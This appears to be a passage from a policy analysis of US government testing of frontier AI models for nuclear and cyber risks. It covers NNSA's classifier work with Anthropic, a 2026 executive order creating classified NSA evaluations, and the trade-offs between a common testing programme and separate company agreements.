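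At first this would make little difference. The classifier would work as well in March as in February, and a recent test result would still describe a model that people were using. But the result would not cover new models that NNSA hadn't tested. Suppose each new model had a 5% chance of being the first to give serious help with a weapon, in a way that only cleared experts could recognise. The chance that the company had missed such a change would be 23% after five untested releases and 40% after ten. The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation treats each release as independent. If the chance for each release rises as models improve, the total grows faster.

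The classifier also has to do more as the model behind it improves. In Anthropic's tests, it missed about one harmful prompt in 20. That miss rate does little damage when the model knows little about weapons, but it is much more worrying when the model can correct errors in the published literature. People also start giving newer models long tasks instead of asking them questions, and warning signs drawn from conversations with a 2024 model may not fit those tasks.

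A long gap in testing is easier to repair than these figures suggest, because NNSA wouldn't have to test every model it missed. It could answer the most urgent question with one thorough test of the latest version. But that test couldn't take back information users had already gotten from earlier versions. NNSA would also need to have kept its testers, who may have moved to other work, and its record of how quickly models were improving would be incomplete.

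### The new testing programme

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which ordered a new government programme to test AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. NSA and other agencies were to develop the classified tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

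Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that being assessed isn't voluntary. Companies may withhold their models, but they can't refuse the label or see the test used to assign it.

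Officials finished the detailed rules by 3 August and presented them to companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the rules on 10 September.

There is no official list of participants. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent representatives to the briefing, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes those companies and Microsoft as taking part. Later in August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models,"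 but did not say who had agreed or whether anyone had yet supplied an unreleased one. Anthropic attended the briefing even though the government was still fighting the company in court.

Nothing public suggests that the programme covers nuclear risk. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, and the section that sets up the programme doesn't list the Department of Energy among the responsible agencies. Officials could have added nuclear tests to the secret rules, or could let NNSA examine a model that NSA has already received. But the order allows limits on how the government uses a company's model, so a developer might have agreed only to hacking tests.

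The time allowed would also be short. NSM-25 had given NNSA 30 days for a first evaluation. A nuclear evaluation that took that long would use up the whole access period, leaving the company no time to fix a problem before its partners received the model. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

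Companies may learn even less from NSA than Anthropic did from NNSA. The order calls for agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes this to mean that NSA's director decides what to share, though the sentence about the director's decision may refer only to which models are covered. Budd wrote because the Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible, since open results help other researchers.

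The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September doesn't fill the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists cyber, biological and chemical threats among the risks that the companies promised to monitor, but not nuclear ones. The signatories also agreed to bring in outside auditors, who would face the same secrecy restrictions as the companies unless the government cleared them.

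### One programme or separate agreements

NNSA could keep working with companies one at a time, or it could run a permanent programme open to all of them, with the same tests, timetable and rules about findings for each.

Separate agreements have worked well as a way to begin. NNSA and Anthropic started before any president had ordered such tests and produced a working classifier within about 18 months. A company may also be more candid when it knows its rivals aren't present. But an agreement with one company depends on that company's relations with the whole government. The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the resulting order endangered a nuclear safety project that neither side had criticised.

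A common programme would be harder to lose in this way, because testers would still have work to do for other developers during a dispute with one. They would keep their skills, computers and questions until the dispute ended. The president who set it up could still end it, as could a successor. NSM-25, which applied to every developer, lasted 19 months. Congress could give a programme firmer support by writing it into law and funding it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, which Congress hasn't passed, that would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and compel developers of the most advanced models to take part.

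The clearest argument for a common programme is equal access. Under separate agreements, the first company to get NNSA's attention receives guidance that its competitors lack, although the public is just as exposed to the competitors' models. But equal treatment would take a lot of NNSA's expert time. If six companies each released a model every two months and each test took 30 days, the agency would have to run about three tests at once, all year round.

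Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the August programme leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This makes the programme a poor guide to equal access. NNSA can test open-weight models without the developer's help once they are public, but by then it is too late to prevent their spread, and users can run them without any classifier. Open-weight models therefore most need testing for nuclear risk before release.

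Both arrangements leave room for political leverage. With separate agreements, officials can threaten to withhold tests from a company that displeases them, and a company can threaten to withhold its next model. A common programme with published conditions for joining and removal would make selective punishment easier to see and to challenge in court. If the rules are secret, as they are in the August programme, outsiders can't tell whether officials excluded a company over its security or its politics.

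Separating testing from purchasing may be the more useful protection. The Pentagon can have sound reasons not to buy a model whose supplier restricts its use, but the public version still needs testing for nuclear risks. The exception in NSPM-11 already allows an agency to end a company's contracts and keep testing its models. But the exception lasts a year at most, the agency head has to report it to the White House, and an official may be reluctant to grant it just after the President has denounced the company.
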